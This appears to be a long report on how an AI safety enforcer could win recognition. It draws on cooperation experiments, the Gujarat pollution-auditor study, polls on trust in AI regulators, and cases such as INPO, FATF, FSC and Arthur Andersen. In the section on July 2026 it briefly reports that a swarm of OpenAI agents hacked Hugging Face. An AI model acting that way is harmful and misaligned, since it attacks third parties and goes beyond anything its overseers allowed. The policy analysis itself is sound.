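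Even with the fine, players earned more by cooperating only if the chance that their partner would also cooperate was above 94%. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the effect did not come from the information a vote gives about what other players want. Deciding together may still have made cooperation the obvious thing for players to expect from each other. *The Democracy Effect*, a later reanalysis, confirms the original result but finds no such effect in another experiment, in which people's pay did not depend on how hard others worked. This pattern fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument that a judge is useful because it leads people to expect the same response from each other. A vote would then help most with safety rules that a developer is willing to follow only if its competitors do.

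An election can add to an enforcer's authority, but only if the voters want effective enforcement, and a group can vote for weak enforcement instead. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted participants into cooperative and non-cooperative groups based on how they had played an earlier public goods game. When the experimenters imposed an institution with heavy punishments, both kinds of group generally obeyed rules that demanded high contributions. When non-cooperative groups developed the institution by voting, it failed to produce high cooperation.

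### Joining and leaving

People can also choose who enforces rules on them by choosing which community to join. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), with 84 participants in sets of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a community without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Only 37% chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and they earned about 39 tokens, compared with 44 for the other players. By the last round, 93% had moved to the community with sanctions. Its members contributed 19 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51, while the few players outside it contributed 3 and earned 42.

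Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. In five of the seven laboratories, the results met all the criteria set in advance: a large majority ended up in the community with sanctions, where they gave more and earned more. The results were weaker in Oxford and Warsaw, where the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. In Oxford, only 64% chose sanctions in the end. In every laboratory, the community with sanctions earned less at first and usually took about five rounds to overtake the other.

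The players' support was pragmatic in Suchman's sense, since they moved once they could see that sanctions were profitable. A voluntary AI safety body might lose its members during the early period when it only costs them money. It would also face a difficulty that the game leaves out, because a developer that doesn't join a safety agreement still benefits if the members' caution prevents an accident that would have damaged the whole industry. In the payoff formula given by Lo Iacono and colleagues, each community shares only its own pot, so players who avoided sanctions got nothing from the contributions of those who accepted them.

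In this experiment every member could punish, so the players accepted a set of rules rather than a particular enforcer. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which players could give someone else their power to punish. Groups whose members each kept their own power failed to overcome free riding. Groups that could transfer it sustained cooperation, because players who contributed but did not want to punish gave their power to others who did.

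An enforcer can emerge without anyone appointing it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, varied how costly it was for each player to punish. The players tacitly left the job to the strongest member, even when that member lost money by doing it. This suggests that an organisation with unusual technical ability or access could become the accepted checker of AI models because everyone expects it to act. That expectation would not show that the others think it has a right to the role.

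### Punishing the wrong people

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the public goods game with 1,120 participants in sixteen cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had given as much as they had or more. Cooperation was lower where this was common, and punishment there did little or nothing to raise it. Such punishment was more frequent in societies with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Revenge is one likely motive, because free riders who have been punished may suspect the biggest contributors of punishing them.

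Giving one player all the power to punish can stop the punishment of contributors without increasing cooperation. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation* reports this result for a player who had imperfect information about what others had contributed. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players move between institutions and varied how well they could observe each other. They had expected players to choose a central punisher unless observation was very poor, but its success also depended on whether it helped players avoid the punishment of contributors.

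Something similar could happen in AI if a watchdog relies on what developers publish. A company that describes its safety practices in detail gives critics more promises to check than one that says very little, and may attract more accusations even if it is more careful. Other developers could reasonably conclude that openness is a mistake.

People also judge an enforcer by whether they agree with its rules. In one of the experiments in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, more than 500 participants considered an authority that punished someone. Those who were led to see the act as less wrong thought the authority was less legitimate and were less willing to comply with it in future. Each unpopular punishment seems to reduce an enforcer's authority. An AI regulator that began by penalising trivial paperwork errors could therefore find it harder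 to get cooperation over a dangerous model.

### How an enforcer is paid

It is difficult to tell respect for an enforcer from fear of it. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022), in *Identifying legitimacy*, explain that whatever makes people more willing to comply for its own sake usually also changes what they stand to gain or lose by complying. They had therefore studied bystanders in an earlier experiment, *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (2015). One player, the "authority", could punish one of the others after seeing their contributions. The players it had not targeted then chose whether to help or hinder it.

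When players could easily see an authority's decisions, they were more willing to help one on a fixed salary than one that kept the penalties it collected. This difference remained after Dickson and colleagues allowed for players' material interests. But a fixed salary was not enough by itself to maintain support, which fell when the salaried authority's decisions were harder to see.

The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia with a similar result. Punishment by leaders raised cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee for the role, not when they profited from the punishments. An AI regulator funded by its own fines would probably invite the same suspicion. The opposite problem is more common among outside evaluators, which often depend on money or access from the companies they examine.

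### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied a real enforcement system in which auditors depend on the firms they inspect. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the state pollution regulator, which can fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

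The auditors had a clear legal mandate but very little recognised authority. They needed a certificate, which they could lose for filing false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, hardly anyone took the reports seriously. The regulator thought them too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow them up. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile factory, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

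Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions for the new arrangement. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the original visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

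Towards the end of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues also had the colleges back-check some of the plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant when the true figure was about 56%. At plants under the new system, this gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about 5, a fall of roughly 80% in false reports of compliance.

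Many audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant that had not chosen it than at one that had, so better auditors did not cause the change.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

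The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The factories probably cut pollution because accurate reports made the regulator's power more dangerous to them, rather than because they respected auditors more. Honest reports from an independent AI evaluator would probably need to be backed by a similar power.

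Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They do have some weaker evidence about the parts:

| Change | Why it might work | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant cannot shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Pay covers the real cost and does not depend on the result | None, but extra income alone cannot explain why the same firm reported differently under the two systems |
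| Back-checks | An auditor who invents readings may get caught | Auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent back-check of one of their clients |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest work pays better | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, though its timing was not random |

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that still chose its auditor could pay for leniency on the side even if the official fee came from a pool. Back-checks would do little to deter an auditor whose reputation for leniency brought in more work. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too small could not afford to take the measurements. A government that only moved AI evaluators' fees into a common fund, but still let developers choose the evaluators, could not count on a similar result.

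Some of the package would be hard to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they used different tests or had different access. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and random assignment means less when only a handful of organisations can do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. One such field is finance, where companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen.

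Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### From players to companies

The stakes in the laboratory games were tiny. The Brown students voted on a fine worth 24 cents and went home with about $25 on average. Someone who gives up a few cents out of respect for a vote might not give up a product launch worth billions of dollars. Larger stakes could also strengthen the case for a common enforcer, since there is more to lose if everyone defects, but these experiments did not vary the stakes enough to tell.

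The players were individuals who decided for themselves. A company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and investors, and those who agreed to an enforcer may have left by the time it rules against the company. Governments also change, and a new one may not feel bound by an institution its predecessor helped set up. The factories in Gujarat were real businesses, but all were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital, and had far less influence over their regulator than a large AI developer has.

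Nobody in the games could lobby the enforcer. In the Brown experiment a computer collected the fine, and the Ugandan monitors held power only as long as the game lasted, so there was no time to offer them a job or press a legislature to weaken them. Even in Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for their fees, so the factories had little chance to influence either. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade over time if, for example, the staff who did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. Large AI developers would have years to influence whoever assigns their auditors.

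## Surveys of whom people trust to enforce AI rules

In the experiments, an enforcer could fine the participants. Most members of the public will never be subject to fines from an AI enforcer, but as voters and customers they help decide whether one gets a mandate and whether a developer suffers for ignoring it. In recent polls, large majorities want someone outside the companies to check AI, but far fewer trust any particular government to do it well.

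### Trust in governments

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey conducted between January and April 2025. Pew asked 3,605 adults in the United States and 28,333 in 24 other countries how much they trusted each of four authorities "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could also answer that they were not sure. The table gives the share with a lot of trust or some trust.

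| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

People can evidently trust a regulator they never elected. Five years after leaving the EU, the British trust it to regulate AI as much as they trust their own country. Americans trust the EU about as much as they trust the United States, and fewer distrust the EU (40%) than the United States (47%). Greeks trust even China more than their own country.

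Few respondents could have judged the EU on its record, though, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025. In Japan, 37% were not sure whether they trusted the EU. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI but 35% had heard nothing at all about AI, so at least 24% of Indian adults must have been in both groups.

These people were probably expressing their general opinion of their country. The same seems true elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) shows that 61% of Poles with a favourable view of the EU trust it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the figures for the United States are 57% and 12%. Feelings about AI also make a difference. Among Greeks, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trust the EU to regulate it, compared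 with only 30% of those mainly concerned.

Trust in a national regulator also depends on who is in power. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, the party with more trust switched after a change of president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats. The two questions were worded differently, so the sizes of the gaps are not comparable. An AI regulator that people see as part of the administration could gain and lose much of its public support at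 each election, whatever the quality of its work.

Small differences in wording can also change a country's apparent rank. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In Pew's survey, the American figure was 44%, twice the Greek figure. The 13-point difference does not show that American trust fell, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

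People can want rules without trusting existing institutions. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but only slightly more confident in those who oversee it. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups in the United States. The public sample consisted of 5,410 adults interviewed in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence*. The expert sample consisted of 1,013 people, according to eWeek.

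About 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. But 53% of the experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Knowing more about AI apparently does not make people much more willing to trust the government or the industry with it.

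The experts' employers made a bigger difference. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups held similar views of the government. The gap may come partly from what people in industry see at work, and partly from loyalty or the kind of person who takes a job there. A panel of "independent experts" could reach different conclusions about a developer depending on whether its members came from universities or companies.

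### Government, companies or independent bodies

Americans support almost every kind of check on AI when pollsters ask about each one separately. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found majority support for government regulation, rules agreed among companies, testing by independent experts and cooperation between countries. These answers don't show who respondents think should prevail if a government and an independent tester disagree.

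Questions that force a choice are more informative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. They preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the same survey, 78% chose mandatory standards and 8% chose no regulation, but the wording contributed to that margin. The description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users.

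The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should decide how advanced AI is developed. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth, so they had some support as decision-makers even in a survey by one of their critics.

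Americans who want government regulation of AI mostly want the federal government to do it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in February and March that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were not sure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to prefer the states. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* that there was strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test of AI systems. California and New York have nevertheless passed their own laws.

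### After the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The polls provide little evidence on whether an incident like this changes whom people trust.

Annenberg asked nearly the same panel of about 1,300 Americans the same question twice. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, a difference small enough to be chance. The second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction to the hack. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by 12 points between the rounds, so the panel's views on other AI questions could change.

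Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,202 adults interviewed from 24 to 27 September, well after the incidents, supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) adds that the question asked about support even if the standards slowed development, and that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In June, before the hack, Verasight had found 89% in favour of independent review. One question was about standards and the other about who reviews a model before its release, so the lower September figure does not show a fall in support. The results suggest that support for outside checks was already so high that an incident could hardly have raised it.

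Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before Trump and technology executives announced the White House Accord, in which companies promised third-party assessments and stricter internal controls, so its results reflect public opinion before the Accord. The public was sceptical of both Trump and the companies. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either major party had an advantage on the issue.

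### When the question names a real body

People asked whether they trust "independent experts" can each imagine experts they like. One person may think of a university laboratory and another of a government institute. A real evaluator has particular staff, funders and past dealings with the companies it tests, any of which may make people trust it less.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) indirectly tests whom people trust to enforce AI rules. Of the 1,690 American adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky one. Verasight then asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. It also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe.

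| Question | Government | Companies | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead on safety standards? (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight) | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| Who is better trusted to determine whether a model is safe, the US government or Anthropic? (Verasight) | 30% | 14% | 56% |

More than half the respondents said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion about the government and Anthropic. Those who chose a side still favoured the government, by 68% to 32%, compared with 75% to 25% on the general question. So naming a specific case mainly reduced the number of people with a view, and changed the balance between them much less. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since a person can think the government should have the final say and still believe Anthropic understands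 the model better.

By contrast, 89% of respondents favoured independent review and 11% opposed it, with nobody recorded as undecided. These figures include people who said elsewhere in the survey that they did not know enough to judge, so some of the support is probably guesswork by people who had never thought about the matter.

Naming an independent evaluator would be a more direct test. A pollster could ask one group whether "independent experts" should review AI models and another whether METR should. METR is much less famous than the US government, so even more people would probably have no opinion. The pollster could tell a third group that METR's access depends on the developers' permission, to test whether people still support independent review when they know it often works this way.

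### Experiments within surveys

Survey experiments can show why people accept an institution, which ordinary polls cannot, by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of it. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg did this in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), with respondents in four countries and organisations in seven policy areas. An organisation's decision-making procedures and its results both affected how legitimate people thought it was. If the same is true of AI bodies, a testing institute's good technical work alone could not make up for closed or one-sided procedures, at least to the public.

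*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2021) reports experiments in three countries on how praise and criticism of five international organisations affect people's views of them. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise.

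A self-declared AI enforcer is therefore at a disadvantage, because its own account of its merits will persuade fewer people than a government's or a campaign group's. Endorsement by others should help it, but criticism from a minister could hurt it more than praise would help. Praise and criticism might have a larger effect on AI bodies than on long-established organisations, because most people have no existing opinion of AI bodies. The effect might also be smaller, if people ignore disputes about an institute they have never heard of.

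### From opinion to compliance

A poll of the public cannot establish that a developer would obey an evaluator's verdict. Only a few executives and directors at each company have the power to delay a model, and a random sample of adults will almost never include one. Pew also surveyed experts in private businesses, who are closer to these decision-makers, but an engineer's confidence in her industry does not show what her chief executive would do if an evaluator advised against a launch.

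Respondents can also support an enforcer without giving anything up. Quinnipiac made its question more demanding by mentioning slower development, and 81% said that safety should come before innovation. But 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China is important, and the poll did not establish which of the two goals they would give up. It would be more revealing to ask whether people would stop using a chatbot after a named body found that its developer had broken a safety standard, though some who said yes would still keep using it.

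Public opinion can still affect enforcement by changing what companies and politicians expect of each other. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to suspend their contracts with a developer, a poll in which 89% want independent review might make each company more confident that customers would approve of a suspension. But neither company could learn from the poll whose review the other would follow.

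## How enforcers in other industries won and lost recognition

Other industries have had decades to settle whose judgments to accept. Nuclear operators, finance ministries and timber buyers came to follow enforcers that could punish almost no one directly. American auditors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had legal backing, but each lost much of their standing soon after a disaster.

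### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December, two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mostly of their own chief executives.

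Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since, according to a section INPO wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO now has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from their dues. The NRC also accepted INPO early. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that in 1982 the NRC cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar and more thorough. But GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

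The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It described inspection teams of about 20 people who spent two weeks at each site every two years and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies' plants who joined for a single inspection.

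Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gathered the chief executives of nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's CEO calls, "you call him back immediately."

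The executives had a reason to care about each other's plants, because they believed another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The title of the main independent study, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this belief. Most utilities at the time were also regional monopolies, so an executive who lent engineers to a struggling plant was not helping a competitor.

Insurance and federal regulation reinforce this peer pressure, although Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits peer pressure, rather than federal authority or penalties, with making INPO work. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums for sites with the best grades. It also requires a utility that leaves INPO to arrange equivalent oversight, and the oil-spill commission thought the insurer would quickly consider cancelling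 that utility's policy. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out, and the NRC can close the plant.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them, even after more inspections and letters, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the oil-spill commission, this was when the industry learned that INPO had real influence, nine years after its founding. Peer pressure alone was not enough, because the company held out against INPO for years and gave way only after the regulator closed its plant.

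American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience. Critics object that INPO doesn't publish its grades, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

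INPO now has to win recognition from companies founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to a framework designed for much larger reactors. The NRC was also planning fewer inspections, partly because it considered the industry's own safety culture so strong. If the new companies don't join, the NRC will be relying on a safety culture that they don't share.

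### Money laundering and the grey list

In 1989 the G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which wrote forty recommendations on how states should stop criminals from hiding money. The sixteen members, nearly all of them rich, had appointed themselves to write rules for banks worldwide. In 2000 FATF blacklisted fifteen jurisdictions, none of which had helped write the rules.

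The FATF gained acceptance later, from several sources. It won the help of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund by dropping its blacklist, and regional bodies modelled on it brought in countries that could not join directly. In 2005 the UN Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement its standards. After the financial crisis, the G20 leaders asked for public lists again, and the FATF resumed naming countries, this time with more warning and an agreed plan for getting off the list. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

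Assessors examine a country's laws and how well they work, publish a report, and check on progress over the next three years. The FATF puts a country with serious gaps that promises to fix them on its "grey list", and the worst cases on its blacklist. It has no legal power to make any country change its policies (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). Grey-listing does not restrict transactions either, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, but foreign banks may respond by cutting a country's access to payment services and trade finance. The banks' legal duties come from their own countries. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that listing alone does not oblige American banks to apply stricter checks to every customer with a link to a listed country.

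The FATF therefore resembles the judge in Hadfield and Weingast's model, who has no power to punish. It is less clear how much the banks punish listed countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* summarises estimates that listing cuts payments into a country by up to 10% and banks' cross-border liabilities by about 16%. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cites a 2021 IMF paper that found capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average. But listed countries have weak institutions and other problems that could also deter investors, and banks may have reacted to the bad evaluation before the listing. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study, found negative correlations mainly between 2008 and 2015 and some positive ones later, and warned against reading either as an effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't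 work the way you think they do*, reran models that had seemed to confirm that markets punish listed countries, and questioned the result.

Governments have mostly acted as though being listed by the FATF drives investors away. A finance minister who expects investors to leave will pass the laws the FATF wants, even if those investors would have stayed. *Greylisted*, published by the compliance software company Silent Eight, counts 114 jurisdictions that the FATF has named, 86 of which made reforms and were removed. On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed four more: Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the blacklist.

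Passing laws is easier than making them work, though. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that assessors rated 84% of outcomes in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. The FATF's treatment of its founders is another weak point. It has grey-listed members including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country, although in 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on who really owns a company.

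### Rival labels for timber

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The next year, environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to do part of what a treaty would have done. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so timber companies cannot write the standard alone. Accredited auditors visit forests, and products from forests that pass can carry the FSC label.

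According to *Hard Choices, Soft Law*, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification scheme could matter only if landowners, forest managers, manufacturers and buyers further down the supply chain accepted it. Buyers moved first. Under pressure from campaigners, the British chain B&Q committed itself early, and Home Depot, the largest seller of timber in the United States, promised in 1999 to favour certified wood. A forest company that ignored the label then risked losing large customers, which was the FSC's only means of enforcing its verdicts.

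The industry responded by founding its own schemes. American paper and timber companies launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European landowners started what became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. In *Governing through markets*, Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2004) followed the contest in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden. They found that the FSC did better where producers depended on foreign customers whom campaigners could reach, and where the industry consisted of a few large companies. It did worse where many small landowners had strong associations that could organise an alternative.

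The industry's side won by area, with PEFC-endorsed schemes covering somewhat more than 280 million hectares and the FSC about 160 million, or roughly 4% of the world's forests. The two areas overlap heavily. Some buyers stopped distinguishing between the schemes. The US Green Building Council, whose ratings architects use to show that a building is environmentally sound, gave credit only for FSC wood for years, but began accepting rival labels on a trial basis in 2016. Competition had one good effect. To answer comparisons with the FSC, the American industry scheme added outside audits and later separated its board from the trade association.

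The FSC also lost a founding member in 2018, when Greenpeace International left, saying that the label did not protect forests consistently. Forest companies choose and pay their own FSC auditors, and shoppers cannot tell from a plank how the forest it came from was managed. The FSC is one of several recognised enforcers, so a company that finds it too strict can seek certification from another.

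### Arthur Andersen and the auditors' own police

Since the 1930s, American law has required listed companies to publish accounts checked by an independent auditor. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over how auditors work, but the SEC left most of that oversight to the profession. After critical inquiries in Congress, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a programme in 1977 under which audit firms reviewed each other every three years. A Public Oversight Board, paid for by the firms, supervised it.

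The SEC accepted the arrangement for a quarter of a century. Investors and banks relied on audit opinions every day, and an auditor's refusal to sign could ruin a company, but the firms' verdicts on each other had very little force. The largest firms took turns reviewing one another, and each knew that it would soon be reviewed itself. In 2000, the Public Oversight Board began a special review of whether the firms were complying with independence rules, and the profession's body refused to pay for it.

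Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships that Andersen allowed it to keep off its books. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. About a month later, Andersen announced that its competitor Deloitte had completed a peer review and found Andersen's quality controls sound.

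In March 2002, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. Many clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Clients had paid for Andersen's signature because investors trusted it, and it lost its value when that trust ended, regardless of how the courts ruled.

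The profession also lost its role in policing itself at this time. The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself in early 2002. In July, after the collapse of the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, the Senate voted 99 to 0 for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The board is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, so the audit firms it inspects cannot withhold money for an inquiry. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

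Several of the new board's staff gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, in some cases while seeking jobs at the firm or after moving there. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly for using the lists. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

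The FAA has had a statutory mandate to certify aircraft since 1958 and has always delegated some of the work, because manufacturers know their designs better than government engineers do. For decades it appointed individual engineers at companies such as Boeing to approve technical data on its behalf. Under rules adopted in 2005, the FAA began to authorise whole units within companies, and the companies rather than the FAA selected and managed their members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

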